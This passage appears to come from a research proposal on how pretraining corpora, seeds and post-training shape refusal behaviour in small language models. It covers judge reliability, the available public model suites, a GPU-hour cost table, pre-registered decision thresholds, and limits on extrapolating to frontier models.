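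The method for recognising refusals must work equally well in every condition. *Similar Models Learn Differently* searched for ten stock patterns in the first 300 characters of an answer. The search agreed with WildGuard on 97–99% of answers, but a search like this could miss many refusals with varied openings and so create a false effect. In Chang and colleagues' first audit, WildGuard's weighted agreement with human labels was 88.0%, below the 90% they had predicted.

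Checking the judge separately for each condition takes many labels. The group labelled 200 answers by hand after the safety data swap, but the share of WildGuard's "complied" verdicts that people would confirm could still have been anywhere from 58% to 87%.

### Public models for the experiment

Among the main public suites, only DataDecide offers several corpora and several full runs per corpus at a useful size. According to *DataDecide* (2025), the suite covers 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and has more than 30,000 checkpoints. Its developers published no settings file or optimizer states, but Chang and colleagues rebuilt the settings from the code and reproduced the released starting weights exactly. At smaller sizes, some seeds trained for much longer than others, so the 1-billion-parameter runs give the cleanest comparison.

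The newest large suite is Delphi, from the open project Marin. *Meta Models* (2026) reports 88 runs, including three seeds each at budgets of $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ operations and one run at $10^{23}$. The model card for one of these runs, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, lists a single public data mixture and describes a pipeline that reproduces it. Parameter counts can be misleading here, because this 6.7-billion-parameter model was trained on only 7 billion tokens.

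| Suite | Corpora | Full runs per corpus | Data and checkpoints | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataDecide | 25 | 3 at 1 billion parameters | Both public | No larger models |
| Pythia, with its extra seeds | 1 | Up to 10 per size | Both public | Extra seeds only up to 410 million parameters |
| OLMo 2 and 3 | 1 main mixture per model | 1 | Both public | No repeated full runs |
| Delphi | 1 | 3 at each of two large budgets | Both public | No second corpus |

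Marin also has smaller models trained on several corpora. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 transformers with budgets of $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations, and Marin lists collections of such models for Nemotron, CommonPile and DCLM. Even the largest of these budgets is a sixth of what a DataDecide 1-billion-parameter run needs.

OLMo's branches are poor substitutes for separate seeds because they share most of their training. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found that models disagree less the later they branch from a common run, so branches would understate how much separate runs differ.

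The experiment also needs to check which weights each public checkpoint was trained from. Chang and colleagues tried to reproduce OLMo 2 1B's post-training from the base weights named in its model card. Their model correlated with the released chat model at 0.811, whereas two of their own post-training runs with different seeds correlated at 0.933. They then compared the weights and found that the released model had started from another branch in the same repository. Starting from that branch raised the correlation with the released model to 0.949.

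### What the experiment would cost

Training a transformer takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens therefore needs

$$6 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{11} = 6 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}$$

An H200 GPU can do about $10^{15}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If training used 40% of that, one run would take about 420 GPU-hours. Chang and colleagues' runs took about 745 because they used only about 22%, so the table uses their figure. Their post-training took 29.9 GPU-hours per model, and sampling and judging the answers took another 1.87.

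| Part of the experiment | Number | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Main design with two post-training seeds | 144 models | 4,575 |
| New harmful requests | 6 models | 190 |
| Pretraining with DeltaNet | 3 runs | 2,235 |
| Post-training the DeltaNet models | 12 models | 380 |
| Total | | 7,380 |

The DeltaNet figure assumes that these runs take as many GPU-hours as transformer runs. The total is about 38 days on one eight-GPU machine, or roughly $22,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. A third corpus would add about 2,290 GPU-hours. Chang and colleagues' whole study took 11,397 GPU-hours.

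Reusing the six DataDecide models saves about 4,470 GPU-hours, nearly as many as the main design uses. Training another seed of OLMo 2 1B would take about 30,000 GPU-hours at the same efficiency, because it trained on 40 times as many tokens as each DataDecide model.

Software settings also affect how much compute is needed. Chang and colleagues cut post-training from 66.0 to 29.8 GPU-hours for the same model by changing how the training software divided its data among the GPUs. Without that change, the main design would need about 5,200 more GPU-hours.

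The table leaves out two kinds of work. Testing whether one model's refusal direction works in another requires new answers for each pair of models, so researchers would have to choose a sample of pairs in advance. People would also have to write the human refusals, and at three minutes each, 5,000 refusals would take 250 hours. A few thousand should be enough, since *Refuse without Refusal* used only 256 examples to teach base models to refuse nearly all the harmful requests in its tests.

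### Predictions to fix in advance

The experiment has two outcomes, six terms and several interactions, so some result will appear to support almost any explanation. Researchers should therefore turn the table of predictions into numerical rules before training. For example, a term could count as present if it is at least 0.03 and its interval over base models excludes zero, absent if the whole interval lies between −0.03 and 0.03, and undecided otherwise. The exact threshold is a matter of judgement, but without one, a small and noisy template term could be read as evidence for or against copied formats.

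Tolerances for technical checks should come from measured noise. Chang and colleagues decided to stop if their reproduction of OLMo 2 1B's refusal rates was off by more than 3 percentage points on any source of prompts. It was off by 5.2 points on one source, but two of their post-training seeds differed by 5.6 points on that same source. They went ahead and recorded the decision. That was reasonable, but a tolerance based on the variation between seeds would have avoided the problem.

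### From 1 billion parameters to frontier models

Results from 1-billion-parameter models may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger and go through much longer post-training. Some differences between seeds probably shrink with size, but slowly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much next-token predictions differ between base models with different seeds. In the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families, this disagreement fell in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ lies between 0.138 and 0.200. If the trend continued, disagreement between models a thousand times larger would still be 25–39% as high.

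Disagreement about refusals may follow another pattern. Chang and colleagues predicted that the effect of sharing a run would shrink as models grew. The effect measured by refusals went from 0.204 at 150 million parameters to 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. But the effect measured by whether answers were harmful rose from 0.064 to 0.114 and then 0.165 at the same sizes. Because the direction of the trend depends on the label, these results give little basis for extrapolating to models hundreds of times larger.

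Delphi would allow a direct test at an intermediate size. Its largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, or 24 tokens per parameter. If the runs at $10^{22}$ operations used the same ratio, their models have about 8 billion parameters. Applying four kinds of post-training to each of the three seeds at that size would produce 12 models and take about 3,000 GPU-hours, assuming that GPU-hours grow in proportion to model size. Marin also registered a forecast of the largest run's final loss, based on smaller models, and it was accurate to within 0.2%. Researchers could likewise use the smaller Delphi models to predict the author, template and opening terms before measuring them at 8 billion parameters.

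Larger open models are useful mainly for spot checks. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that Marin 32B tied with Olmo 3 32B on its evaluation suite, so the two are a fairly well-matched pair from different developers. However, each is a single run, and Marin's team had to clean the data and change the shuffling method partway through. The Delphi test would also leave out reinforcement learning and written reasoning, which frontier developers use heavily. Training with reasoning has already changed refusal geometry in models of 8–9 billion parameters.
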